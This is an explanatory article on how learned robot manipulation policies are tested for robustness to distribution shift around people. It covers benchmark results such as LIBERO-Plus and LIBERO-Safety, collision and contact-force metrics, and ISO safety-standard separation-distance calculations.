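# Testing learned robot policies around people: robustness to clutter, movement and other unfamiliar conditions

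## What does distribution shift mean for a robot that works near people?

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a machine-learning system's training data and those it meets in testing or use. In robotics the system is usually a learned policy, a program that maps what a robot senses to its next movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of the field, lists folding laundry, making espresso and cleaning unfamiliar homes among the things such policies can now do. But policies with excellent test scores may fail after changes that would not trouble a person, such as a new camera angle. A robot working near people can hurt someone when it fails, and the people are also one of the conditions that may differ from the training data.

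### Policies, demonstrations and episodes

At each step, a policy receives an observation, which consists of images from one or more cameras, readings of the robot's joint positions and, usually, an instruction in ordinary language. The policy outputs a movement command and the robot carries it out. The scene changes a little, and the loop repeats with new images until the task succeeds or time runs out. Each full run is called an episode, and a policy's success rate is the share of episodes in which it completes the task.

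Most policies learn from demonstrations. An operator steers the robot through a task by remote control, often dozens of times, while a recorder stores each observation *o* with the operator's action *a*. The standard training method, behavioural cloning, then adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) writes this as maximising the sum of log π(*a* | *o*) over all recorded pairs. The formula scores how closely the policy matches the operator at each step and has no term for finishing the task.

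Two families of large policies appear in most recent tests. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network pretrained on images and text, which developers then train to output robot actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) defines a world-action model (WAM) as one that couples its choice of actions with a prediction of future observations. Most current WAMs start from a network pretrained to generate video.

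Large VLAs produce outputs only a few times per second, but a robot arm needs commands tens of times per second. Developers therefore have the policy predict a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot executes all or part of it before the policy uses a new image. If a person reaches across the table just after the camera captures an image, the actions predicted from that image will not be adjusted for the person's hand.

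### Shift and the success drop

Every test draws its episodes from some range of conditions: where the objects start, how the light falls, how the instruction reads. That range, with a probability for each case, is the evaluation distribution *D*. To create a shift, a tester applies a transformation φ with a chosen setting η, for instance "move the camera" with the setting "ten centimetres to the left":

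D′ = φ(D; η)

The definition follows *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) and requires that φ leave the task and the success criterion unchanged. Otherwise a tester could produce any result by making the task or the criterion harder. If S(D) is the success rate on the ordinary test, or nominal success, and S(D′) is the rate on the changed test, the success drop is S(D) − S(D′), in percentage points. A policy that succeeds in 95% of ordinary episodes and in 60% of those with the moved camera has a drop of 35 points.

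The definition compares conditions with the ordinary test, but the policy is affected by how they differ from its training data. The two comparisons usually agree, since most benchmarks test close to the conditions they train on. When they disagree, a change that looks drastic may be no shift at all for the policy. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a large simulation platform, varied the brightness of the lighting, and the VLA π0.5 did about as well as before, probably because the policy's training had included artificially altered images. Its success fell, however, when the arm started from joint positions that were unusual in its training data.

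The effect of a shift can also depend on its timing. A static shift is present from the start of an episode and lasts throughout, whereas a runtime change occurs after the robot has begun to act. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *LIBERO-MAX* why the same alteration can have different effects in the two cases. When a runtime change occurs, the robot is in a position it reached by acting on the old scene, and it may still have actions queued from an old image. It may also have moved closer to the goal. A policy may therefore succeed when the camera is displaced from the start but fail when the camera moves halfway through a grasp, or the reverse.

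### How small errors grow

A policy's own errors can cause distribution shift, even if a tester changes nothing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The gripper closes off-centre, the next images show a situation that no demonstration contained, and the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in situations that the demonstrator visited, the number of mistakes over an episode of T steps can reach T²ε, compared with an expected Tε if errors did not compound, according to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

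To illustrate the difference, suppose ε is 0.001, or one error in a thousand steps. Assume also the worst case, in which the policy never recovers from its first error and every later step is wrong.

| Steps in the episode | Chance of no error at all | Expected wrong steps if each error stayed isolated | Expected wrong steps if the policy never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
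| 200 | 81.9% | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 67.0% | 0.4 | 70.5 |

Doubling the episode's length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If a shift such as an unfamiliar tablecloth raises the per-step error rate ε from 0.001 to 0.01, the policy still acts correctly 99 times in 100, but its chance of getting through 200 steps without an error falls from 82% to 13%. A shift that barely affects individual actions can therefore greatly reduce the success rate.

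Real policies recover from many slips, so the table overstates the usual damage. Recovery depends largely on whether the training data contain situations like the one the slip produced. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, in which developers run the policy, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data and train again. For continuous movement, the worst case is more severe than the table shows. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes systems in which error over an episode is exponentially larger than error on the demonstrations, depending on how strongly the physical system amplifies small disturbances.

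Compounding errors are also a common argument for long action chunks. With chunks of ten actions, a policy makes 20 decisions in a 200-step episode instead of 200, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) sets out and tests this argument. With longer chunks, though, the robot spends more time acting on old images.

### Four sources of shift

Testers study several kinds of change. Changes in appearance, such as new lighting, colours or textures, alter the camera image but not the movement the robot needs to make. Changes in layout and clutter move the target, add objects that resemble it, or block the path. Other changes affect the robot's own body and sensors. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests some of these, including changes to the camera position, the frequency of control commands, the placement of the robot's base and the height of the table. They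 are easy to overlook because the scene may look ordinary to a bystander even though the same command now moves the gripper to a different spot relative to the objects.

People are the remaining source of shift, and they are harder to classify. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts changes by what they affect into visual, semantic and behavioural categories, which can overlap. Dimming a lamp is a visual change, while moving a cup is both visual and behavioural because the arm must also move differently. A person walking behind the table may change only the image, but a second later the same person can lean into the arm's path or point at a different cup, which changes what the instruction means.

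### Why people are a special case

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) observe in *HABIT* that developers usually record robot datasets in workspaces without people, so many policies have had no chance to learn about them. Many other things are also missing from the data, such as an unfamiliar tablecloth, but people differ from them in three ways.

People move while the robot is acting, so a nearby person causes runtime changes throughout the episode. Any chunk of actions may be out of date before the robot finishes it.

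People also change the task. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark with animated people, distinguishes four ways this happens. A person can signal the goal, for example by holding out an object. A person can complete one of the steps, leaving fewer for the robot. A person can pick up or occupy something the robot needs, which alters when and how it can act. Or a person can work alongside the robot, which leaves the goal unchanged but shrinks the space for safe movement. Only the last comes close to the formal definition of a shift, and even then the criterion for success becomes stricter if the tester counts touching the person as a failure. A drop in success measured with people present therefore tends to reflect both unfamiliar conditions and a changed task.

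Finally, people react to the robot. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call a shift caused by the robot's own controller an endogenous distribution shift. An engineer records how other agents move around a robot, measures the errors in the robot's predictions of their paths, and sets a safety distance wide enough to cover most of those errors. The robot then brakes earlier or swings wider, and the others move differently in response, so the recorded errors no longer match their behaviour. Recording again and resetting the distance changes the motion again. Binny and Dixit prove that repeating this process leads to a stable distribution if the sensitivity of the safety distance to the recorded motion, multiplied by the sensitivity of the motion to the safety distance, is less than one. Their experiments used two or three simulated agents controlled by planning programs,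 so they do not establish that human behaviour would settle in the same way.

A tester can choose a tablecloth and then run any number of policies with it, but people react to the robot, so each policy partly creates the conditions of its own test. A recording of someone stepping around a slow robot is therefore poor evidence of what that person would do near a fast one. Testers can script a simulated person's movements so that every policy faces a comparable scene, but the test then leaves out much of how people react to the robot.

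### Hard tests and shifted tests

A low score around people does not by itself indicate distribution shift. If the training data and the test both include people, the policy faces no shift in that respect, and a low score means the test is hard.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues roughly separates the two. They trained ACT, a comparatively small policy that imitates demonstrations in chunks, on 25 simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each. When trained on demonstrations without people, ACT succeeded in 42% of episodes without people, but averaged only 10% when people helped with the task, interrupted it or worked alongside. When trained on the same number of demonstrations with people in them, it succeeded in 15% of episodes with people and 41% of episodes without them.

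Removing the shift therefore recovered only about five of the 32 points. The tasks were feasible, since a scripted program with full access to the simulator's state, including the person's position and the current subgoal, completed 99% of the benchmark's episodes. Most of ACT's remaining deficit must have another cause, perhaps too few demonstrations for a more complicated task, or the rule that any collision with the person counts as failure. ACT is one small policy, so we can't infer the split for a large VLA from this result. But the result is evidence against assuming that every failure near people comes from a gap in the data that a few more recordings would fill.

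### LIBERO and its near-perfect scores

Many robustness tests are modified versions of *LIBERO*, a simulated suite that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots can learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside, and none of the scenes include people. Each task comes with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by human operators. A task succeeds when a list of logical conditions holds in the simulator, for example that the drawer is open and the bowl is in it.

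Developers of VLAs later adopted 40 of the tasks as a standard test, in four groups of ten: Spatial (the same objects in different arrangements), Object (different things to pick up), Goal (different aims in one scene) and Long (tasks with more steps). A policy's score is usually its average over the four groups. In the comparison table of *Beyond Which* (2026), two policies from 2024, Octo and OpenVLA, average 75.1% and 76.5%, and the best policy averages 98.9%. The test now hardly separates good policies. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) lists six recent models whose averages all lie within 1.58 points of each other. Kadam and Parsa add that several policies reach such scores with no earlier training on robot data, so scores on the suite cannot measure what large-scale robot data contribute.

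High scores are easier to achieve because the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a test task typically has the same instruction, workspace, objects and goal as its training task, and only the starting positions differ slightly. Policies do not necessarily memorise the exact test scenes, however. *HINT-WAM* (2026) checked this on LIBERO's 90 shorter tasks, where one version of its policy succeeded in 78.9% of episodes from the official starting positions and 80.9% from fresh random ones. A policy that had memorised the official positions should have done better on those. But both sets of positions belong to tasks that the policy had trained on, so the check does not answer the larger criticism that the tests are too similar to the training. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* illustrates how some high-scoring policies still carry out the usual grasp after a tester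 has removed the target object.

Only the robot disturbs the scene in LIBERO, which also matters for work around people. Lazzati and colleagues compared ordinary chunked policies with policies that compute a fresh action at every step from an observation several steps old. On LIBERO's 90 shorter tasks, the delayed policies did as well or better. The operators' recorded actions were easier to predict from the image ten steps earlier than from the current one, which suggests that human operators act with a lag. An old image does little harm when only the robot changes the scene, but near a moving hand the image's age may determine whether the arm stops in time, and a score of 98% on LIBERO does not measure that.

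## What counts as a failure when a person is nearby?

LIBERO checks only whether the scene ends up as the task requires, so an episode can count as a success even if the arm struck something on the way. When a person is nearby, how the robot moves matters too, so testers record whether it touched anyone, how close it came, how hard it pressed and how smoothly it moved. Industrial safety standards focus instead on whether the robot could stop in time or would hit softly enough.

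### Collisions, distance and force

The simplest measure is the collision rate, the share of episodes in which the robot touches a person or a forbidden object. Benchmarks differ on what counts as a touch. SafeLIBERO adds a hazard object to LIBERO's scenes, and its code records a collision when that object has moved by more than 1 mm, summed over the three axes. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) points out that the hazard can move without the robot touching it. For instance, the arm may have pushed a bowl against it. The code also misses a light touch that doesn't move the hazard. *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) counts control steps rather than episodes, so its collision rate is the percentage of steps with contact. If an arm touches an obstacle during one step in a hundred in every episode, its collision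 rate is 1% when counted by step and 100% when counted by episode.

Distance measures also register near misses. At each time step, Zhou and colleagues compute the shortest distance between the robot and the simulated person's body. They report the smallest distance in each episode, averaged over episodes, and the share of time steps in which the distance is below 10 cm. An arm that quickly passes a hand once at 2 cm does worse on the first measure, but much better on the second, than an arm that hovers 8 cm from the hand for a minute.

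Contact force indicates how bad a touch was. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored episodes from LIBERO and from the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa-365 against eight kinds of limit, including a ceiling of 200 newtons (N) on contact forces and limits on tilting a held object, letting it slip or pushing nearby objects aside. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO episodes, yet each broke at least one limit in 18–28% of its episodes. In the kitchens, policies that succeeded more often were hardly safer. Among five policies that faced the same starting conditions, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of episodes without a violation ranged only from 48.9% to 52.0%.

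Contacts of 201 N and 500 N count the same under a simple limit, so Fan and colleagues also compute a severity score that rises from 0 at 200 N to 1 at 400 N. The simulated forces are approximate, because the simulator resolves contact only once per step and so smooths brief impacts. This affects the typical LIBERO episode with a force violation, in which the force exceeded the limit for a single control step. The scenes also contain no people, so the results describe collisions with furniture and objects.

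### Smoothness of motion

An arm can keep its distance and still move in lurches that a bystander can't anticipate. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, measure smoothness through jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Their measure is the log-dimensionless jerk (LDLJ):

LDLJ = −ln [ (T³ / v²) · ∫ ‖d³x/dt³‖² dt ]

Here x(t) is the position of the moving gripper, T the duration of the movement and v its peak speed. The integral runs from 0 to T and adds up the squared jerk. The factor T³/v² cancels the units, so a movement gets the same score whether the robot performs it slowly or quickly. Higher values mean smoother motion. The minimum-jerk curve, a common model of a smooth reach between two resting points, has an LDLJ of about −5.3.

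Longer tasks with several stages have much lower values. On one set of tasks with a simulated hand in the way, Cui and colleagues report −14.47 for a motion planner and −17.47 for π0.5. The scale is logarithmic, so the gap of 3 means π0.5 had about 20 times as much normalised squared jerk. Pauses also lower the score, because if an arm stands still for as long as it moves, T doubles and the LDLJ falls by ln 8, or about 2.1. The formula doesn't account for people, so an arm that moves smoothly into someone's hand still gets a good score.

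### Keeping apart or hitting softly

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes two established ways to protect people from factory robots without a fence.

With speed-and-separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), factories usually surround the workspace with a light curtain that stops the robot when somebody crosses it. If sensors measure the person's position continuously, some methods let the robot keep operating when the person is only about 0.2 m away.

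Power-and-force limiting allows contact but caps its force and pressure at levels that depend on the body part and the kind of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part that cannot pull back, as when it presses a hand against a table. In transient contact, the body part can recoil, and the specification allows roughly twice the force.

In 2025 ISO moved this material into its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts clause by clause. The formulas for the separation distance are now in a normative annex, which makes them binding. The contact limits for 29 body regions are unchanged and are in an informative annex, although the main text refers to them. A new clause requires whoever installs the robot to measure forces and pressures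 in contact events. Hartmann and colleagues describe the specification as fully absorbed, but according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the standard incorporates most of the specification's requirements.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, and an application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the arm. This works for a robot that welds the same part all year, but a VLA that accepts any instruction has no fixed task program, so it is unclear what an engineer would validate.

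### A worked separation distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance permitted between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d allows for error in the person's measured position, and Z_r allows for error in the robot's.

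If no sensor monitors the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, a walking pace, as *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains. Suppose the robot moves towards the person at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes steadily for 0.3 s. Under steady braking its average speed is half its initial speed, an assumption that *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) also builds into its version of the formula. The first three terms are then:

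- S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
- S_r = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m
- S_s = ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 m

They add up to about 0.77 m, before any allowance for intrusion or sensing errors. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small arm with the same two speeds.

More than four fifths of the distance comes from the person's own movement, so the robot can reduce it most by stopping sooner. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.15 s and the total falls to 0.44 m. Slower reactions increase the distance for the same reason, by 21 cm for each extra tenth of a second. If the robot had to finish a half-second action chunk before stopping, the distance would grow by more than a metre, which is a strong reason to have a separate, faster controller handle the stop.

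The fixed threshold of 10 cm that Zhou and colleagues use is far smaller. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 10 cm in about 0.06 s, before the robot in the example has begun to brake. Even for an arm that reacts in 4 ms and stops within a further 100 ms, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a separation distance of 0.236 m without sensing allowances. If sensors track the person and find them standing still, S_h is zero and the example needs only 0.125 m, which is closer to the threshold. Zhou and colleagues call their threshold a convention of the benchmark and do not claim that it meets a standard. The threshold can be used to rank policies by how much time they spend close to a person, but not to show that a robot would have stopped in time.

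For a reaching hand or arm, engineers assume a speed of 2.0 m/s, which raises the distance in the example to 0.93 m. The stopping time may also be uncertain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a walking humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The study could therefore bound the distance only by using the worst stop it measured, and it does not call the result certified.

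### Do the standards test the policy?

None of these standards prescribes a test of a learned policy's robustness. Under ISO 10218, engineers measure stopping times, contact forces and the reliability of safety functions such as monitored speed. According to *ROBOGATE* (2026), ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 give limited guidance on validating learned policies, and robotics has no established equivalent of the pass-or-fail check that software teams run before a release. *ARC* (2026) reviews work under way at the IEEE, an engineering association, including a project on evaluation methods for robots' "embodied-intelligence capabilities". None of the projects it lists yet produces a certifiable assessment of a deployed robot.

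ISO 10218 is also limited to workplaces where the public has no access and the people near the robot are working adults. Part 2 excludes household products, healthcare and service robots that the public can approach, so many demonstrations of VLAs, such as folding laundry in a home, fall outside it. ISO 13482, a separate standard from 2014, covers personal care robots, and *ARC* also counts it among the standards that assess only a robot's physical behaviour.

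This approach is sensible because a certified monitor that stops the arm whenever a person comes too close protects that person from a collision, whatever the policy outputs. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, the central question for factories is whether certified control layers can constrain decisions that depend on language and images. But a distance monitor covers only some of the hazards. It can't detect whether the mug in the gripper contains boiling water, or whether the policy has misread an instruction. And if the policy keeps steering towards people, the monitor will prevent collisions but stop the robot so often that it is nearly useless.

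### LIBERO-Safety

Benchmarks cover some of what the standards leave out. LIBERO-Safety, the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, tests policies on 75 tasks, divided into five suites with three levels each and five tasks per level.

| Suite | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects at a suitable place | Usual pose | Shifted position | Unfamiliar orientation |
| Human–robot interaction | Standard joint task | Simulated person and objects shift | Reworded instructions |
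| Tabletop avoidance | Still, familiar obstacles | Moving obstacles | Still, unfamiliar obstacles |
| Hand avoidance | Still hand holding an object | Moving hand and object | Unseen objects and hand poses |
| Semantic safety | Openly harmful instruction | Hidden physical hazard | Hazard that depends on context |

LIBERO-Safety uses simulated stand-ins for people, which in the hand-avoidance suite are realistic software-generated hands gripping objects. At level 0 the hand stays still, and at level 1 the simulator moves the hand and its object back and forth along a line or around a circle. A moving hand follows a set schedule regardless of what the robot does. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that such hands lack the unpredictability of real people.

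At every time step, the simulator checks the constraints written into the task. Some forbid contact between the robot and a particular object, or between two objects. Others limit the gripper's force. Any violation ends the episode and counts as a failure, so the success rate is stricter than LIBERO's ordinary score. Fan and colleagues instead left the original success rates unchanged, which keeps them comparable with earlier results but requires readers to look at a second number.

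Cui and colleagues first trained eight policies on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. A motion planner produced these from a few gripper positions a person specified, and people screened the results. The demonstrations cover levels 0 and 1 of the four physical suites, so this training included nothing from level 2. The table gives success rates in percent for levels 0, 1 and 2, and the mean of the twelve results in each row.

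| Policy | Grasping | Interaction | Tabletop avoidance | Hand avoidance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 78.7 / 59.3 / 35.3 | 84.7 / 88.7 / 83.3 | 58.0 / 62.7 / 56.7 | 55.3 / 58.7 / 51.3 | 64 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.7 / 51.3 / 19.3 | 74.7 / 85.3 / 73.3 | 55.3 / 48.7 / 52.7 | 50.7 / 54.7 / 50.0 | 57 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50.0 / 79.3 / 1.3 | 68.0 / 80.0 / 68.7 | 65.3 / 41.3 / 40.0 | 61.3 / 50.7 / 42.7 | 54 |
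| VLA-JEPA | 60.7 / 44.0 / 16.7 | 81.3 / 83.3 / 59.3 | 52.7 / 48.0 / 49.3 | 44.7 / 53.3 / 46.7 | 53 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.3 / 44.0 / 13.3 | 69.3 / 80.7 / 68.0 | 53.3 / 46.0 / 48.0 | 50.7 / 52.0 / 49.3 | 53 |
| UniVLA | 37.3 / 21.3 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 44.0 / 22.0 | 38.7 / 33.3 / 34.7 | 18.0 / 30.0 / 19.3 | 30 |
| π0 | 34.7 / 38.0 / 11.3 | 26.0 / 30.0 / 20.7 | 0.7 / 10.7 / 0.7 | 3.3 / 4.7 / 0.7 | 15 |
| OpenVLA | 6.0 / 8.0 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 22.0 / 0.7 | 13.3 / 3.3 / 12.7 | 0.0 / 20.7 / 0.0 | 8 |

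These scores are far below the 95% or more that several of the same policies reach on LIBERO. The largest drop within a suite comes from objects in unfamiliar orientations, which have nothing to do with people. The hand-avoidance tasks were not harder overall when the hand moved. Seven of the eight policies did better at level 1, where the hand moves, than at level 0, where it stays still. Each level has its own tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of movement. A hand that swings away also leaves the path open part of the time.

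Differences between policies also need careful interpretation. Cui and colleagues trained π0 and π0.5 for the same number of steps, but with batches of 32 examples for π0 and 256 for π0.5. π0, the weaker policy, therefore saw an eighth as many examples, which may account for some of its very low scores.

Training on demonstrations with obstacles mattered. Without any training for the benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 0.7% of episodes and collided in 75.7%. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, it succeeded in 18.7% and still collided in 60.3%. *CarryOn* (2026) reports a similar result on a physical robot. A policy trained to move a carrot on a clear table completed none of 20 attempts without contact when an obstacle was in the way. Adding more demonstrations with obstacles helped less. In the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, ten times as many demonstrations raised π0.5's success rate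 from 48.9% to 51.3% and lowered its collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0%.

An outside test casts some doubt on the published scores. *CarryOn* evaluated the version of π0.5 that Cui and colleagues had trained and released, running 450 episodes in each of the two avoidance suites, and found a violation in 52.6% of episodes. In the original results, π0.5 averaged 57% success on the same suites. A success cannot contain a violation, so at most 43% of the original episodes can have had one. The two evaluations must differ somehow, perhaps in their settings or in how violations were counted. Until someone finds the cause, the absolute scores are less reliable than the small spread between repeated runs suggests.

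In the semantic suite, a model receives an image and an instruction and decides whether the action would be safe, but no robot moves. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of the openly harmful instructions, 40% of those with a hidden hazard and 20% of those that depended on context. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36% of the same three types. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so Cui and colleagues also built a version with harmless instructions mixed in.

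### More collisions at almost the same success rate

Cui and colleagues then changed one condition at a time for π0.5 in the easiest tabletop-avoidance tasks. The last column shows episodes that ended with neither success nor a recorded collision.

| Change | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Other failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 2.7 | 39.3 |
| Image noise | 58.0 | 3.3 | 38.7 |
| Robot's starting position | 60.3 | 4.7 | 35.0 |
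| Camera view | 60.7 | 4.7 | 34.6 |
| Appearance of the scene | 60.0 | 2.0 | 38.0 |
| Unseen objects | 56.7 | 3.3 | 40.0 |
| Objects rearranged | 56.3 | 6.3 | 37.4 |

When the objects were in new places, success fell by only 1.7 points, which would count as negligible in most robustness tests, but collisions more than doubled, rising by 3.6 points. Collisions can rise with little change in the success rate because running out of time and hitting an obstacle both count as failures. The policy already failed in two fifths of the episodes without hitting anything, and a fall in those failures offset about half of the rise in collisions. With a new starting position or camera view, success even rose slightly while collisions went from 2.7% to 4.7%.

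Cui and colleagues attribute the effect of rearrangement to the policies' poor handling of spatial layout, though the test does not establish the cause. The collision counts are also small. The published percentages fit 300 episodes per condition, which would mean 8 collisions without rearrangement and 19 with it, and this was the largest of six differences. A second run could easily give a different ratio. Whatever the ratio, if many episodes fail harmlessly, a tester who records only success can miss a large change in how often the robot hits things.

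### Robots that avoid contact by doing too little

Cui and colleagues examined failed episodes and found many failures other than collisions. Many policies stopped well short of an obstacle or swung back and forth in front of it until time ran out. Some steered the arm into a position from which it could not continue, and others picked up the wrong object. In the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of episodes and failed in some other way in nearly 39%.

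The tasks did not require so much caution. A motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87.0% of the same episodes without a single collision, and took about a quarter less time.

Separate safety layers can cause the same problem. *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* tested several of them on LIBERO scenes with added obstacles and concluded that frequent interventions can delay a task even when the arm avoids contact. Overly conservative stops reduce efficiency in factories, according to *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026). Frequent unnecessary stops also give a robot's owners a reason to loosen its safety settings.

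A robot that never moves has a collision rate of zero, so a tester who ranks policies by collisions alone will favor policies that freeze. Counting only successes without violations fixes this, but it can penalize correct behavior. If a person's hand is resting on the cup the robot is meant to pick up, the robot should wait, but it may then run out of time and fail. Some scenes may also have no safe solution. *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* notes that its extra obstacles may make a collision-free grasp impossible. Giving up is then the best available result, but it still counts as a failure. Counting collisions, time-outs and wrong objects separately helps, and so would recording how often and how quickly the robot gives way to a person.

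A robot that fails at its task can still be dangerous. Fan and colleagues analyzed 18,000 of their episodes and found that the robot broke a safety limit in 58% of the failed ones, compared with 22% of the successful ones. Even stopping can be dangerous, because an arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps pressing.

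## How well do policies cope with clutter, new viewpoints and other changes made before the task starts?

The simplest robustness tests use static shifts, such as a moved camera or a new tablecloth. As of late 2026, many policies handle new lighting and backgrounds well in these tests. They fail much more often when the camera has moved, when the target is in a position that wasn't in the demonstrations, or when other objects are in the arm's way.

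### Building a static test

A tester varies one factor alone over some range and compares the success rate with the nominal rate. The comparison is cleanest when episodes are paired. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each episode twice with the same objects, starting state and random seed, changing only the tested factor in the second run.

The policy must be able to do the ordinary task, because a change can't lower the success rate of a policy that always fails. Wang and colleagues screened 16 long kitchen tasks and kept the four in which their policy, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in at least 12 of 20 ordinary episodes. They excluded two other policies, which had one and two successes in 40 episodes.

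The task must also remain possible after the change. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated scene only if a planning program with full knowledge of the scene can complete the task. Without such a check, a policy may score low only because the tester made the task impossible.

### LIBERO-Plus

The most widely used static test is *LIBERO-Plus*, a modified version of LIBERO. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 14,000 variants of LIBERO's 40 standard tasks by changing seven factors. They removed the variants that all or most of their baseline policies solved and balanced the rest, which left 10,030. Some changes are large, such as moving the outside camera up to twice as far from the scene.

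Under the usual protocol, developers train a policy only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and run each variant once. *StarVLA-α* (2026) explains that the score should measure whether skills learned on LIBERO carry over to changed scenes, which it would not do if the policy also trained on similar variants.

In 2025 Fei and colleagues tested ten policies and found that a new camera view or a new starting pose for the arm lowered success rates the most. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with the camera moved and to 6.6% with the arm in a new pose. New backgrounds lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, by only 4.7 points. Lighting changes also had little effect on policies with a second camera on the wrist. When the testers replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, three such policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes, so the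 close-up view from the wrist was enough for many tasks.

Rewording the instructions also seemed to do little harm, apparently because policies often ignored them. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks as with the real one, and did much worse only on the Long tasks. When the testers named a different object in the same scene, it usually went for the original one.

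Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs. If two changes act independently, and one leaves a policy with 80% of its nominal success rate and the other with 70%, together they would leave it with 56%. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than multiplying the separate results would predict. Scores for single changes therefore tend to overstate how well a policy will do in a room where several things differ at once.

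The table compares that policy's success rates, in percent, with those of two policies from 2026. None of the three was trained on the variants. Ma, Chen and colleagues trained and tested the VLA ABot-M0 in their paper *RoboSeed* (2026), and *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports the results in the last column.

| Factor | Variants | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | ABot-M0 (2026) | PLaW-VLA (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
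| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 41.5 |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 31.9 | 60.8 | 73.5 |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 74.2 | 79.1 | 89.9 |
| Instruction wording | 1,537 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 75.7 |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 75.8 | 90.2 | 55.2 |
| Background | 1,076 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 93.1 |
| All variants | 10,030 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 72.7 |

ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of ordinary episodes, so its overall drop is about 17 points. Nearly all policies now do well when the background or lighting changes, and some newer ones also cope well with an unfamiliar starting pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with an unfamiliar starting pose but 60.9% with a changed camera view.

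Policies fail much more often when the camera has been moved than when it has only been turned. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained only on the ordinary view succeeded in 45.7% of episodes when the camera turned on the spot, 13.2% when it moved around the scene and 1.1% when it moved farther away. *LIBERO-RIG* reports a similar pattern for π0.5 on the Spatial tasks, where the success rate was 97.6% with a turned camera and 75.2% with a moved one, compared with 98.4% under nominal conditions. Turning a camera mostly shifts the picture, but moving it changes how far apart the gripper and the objects appear to be, and the policy needs those distances to reach correctly.

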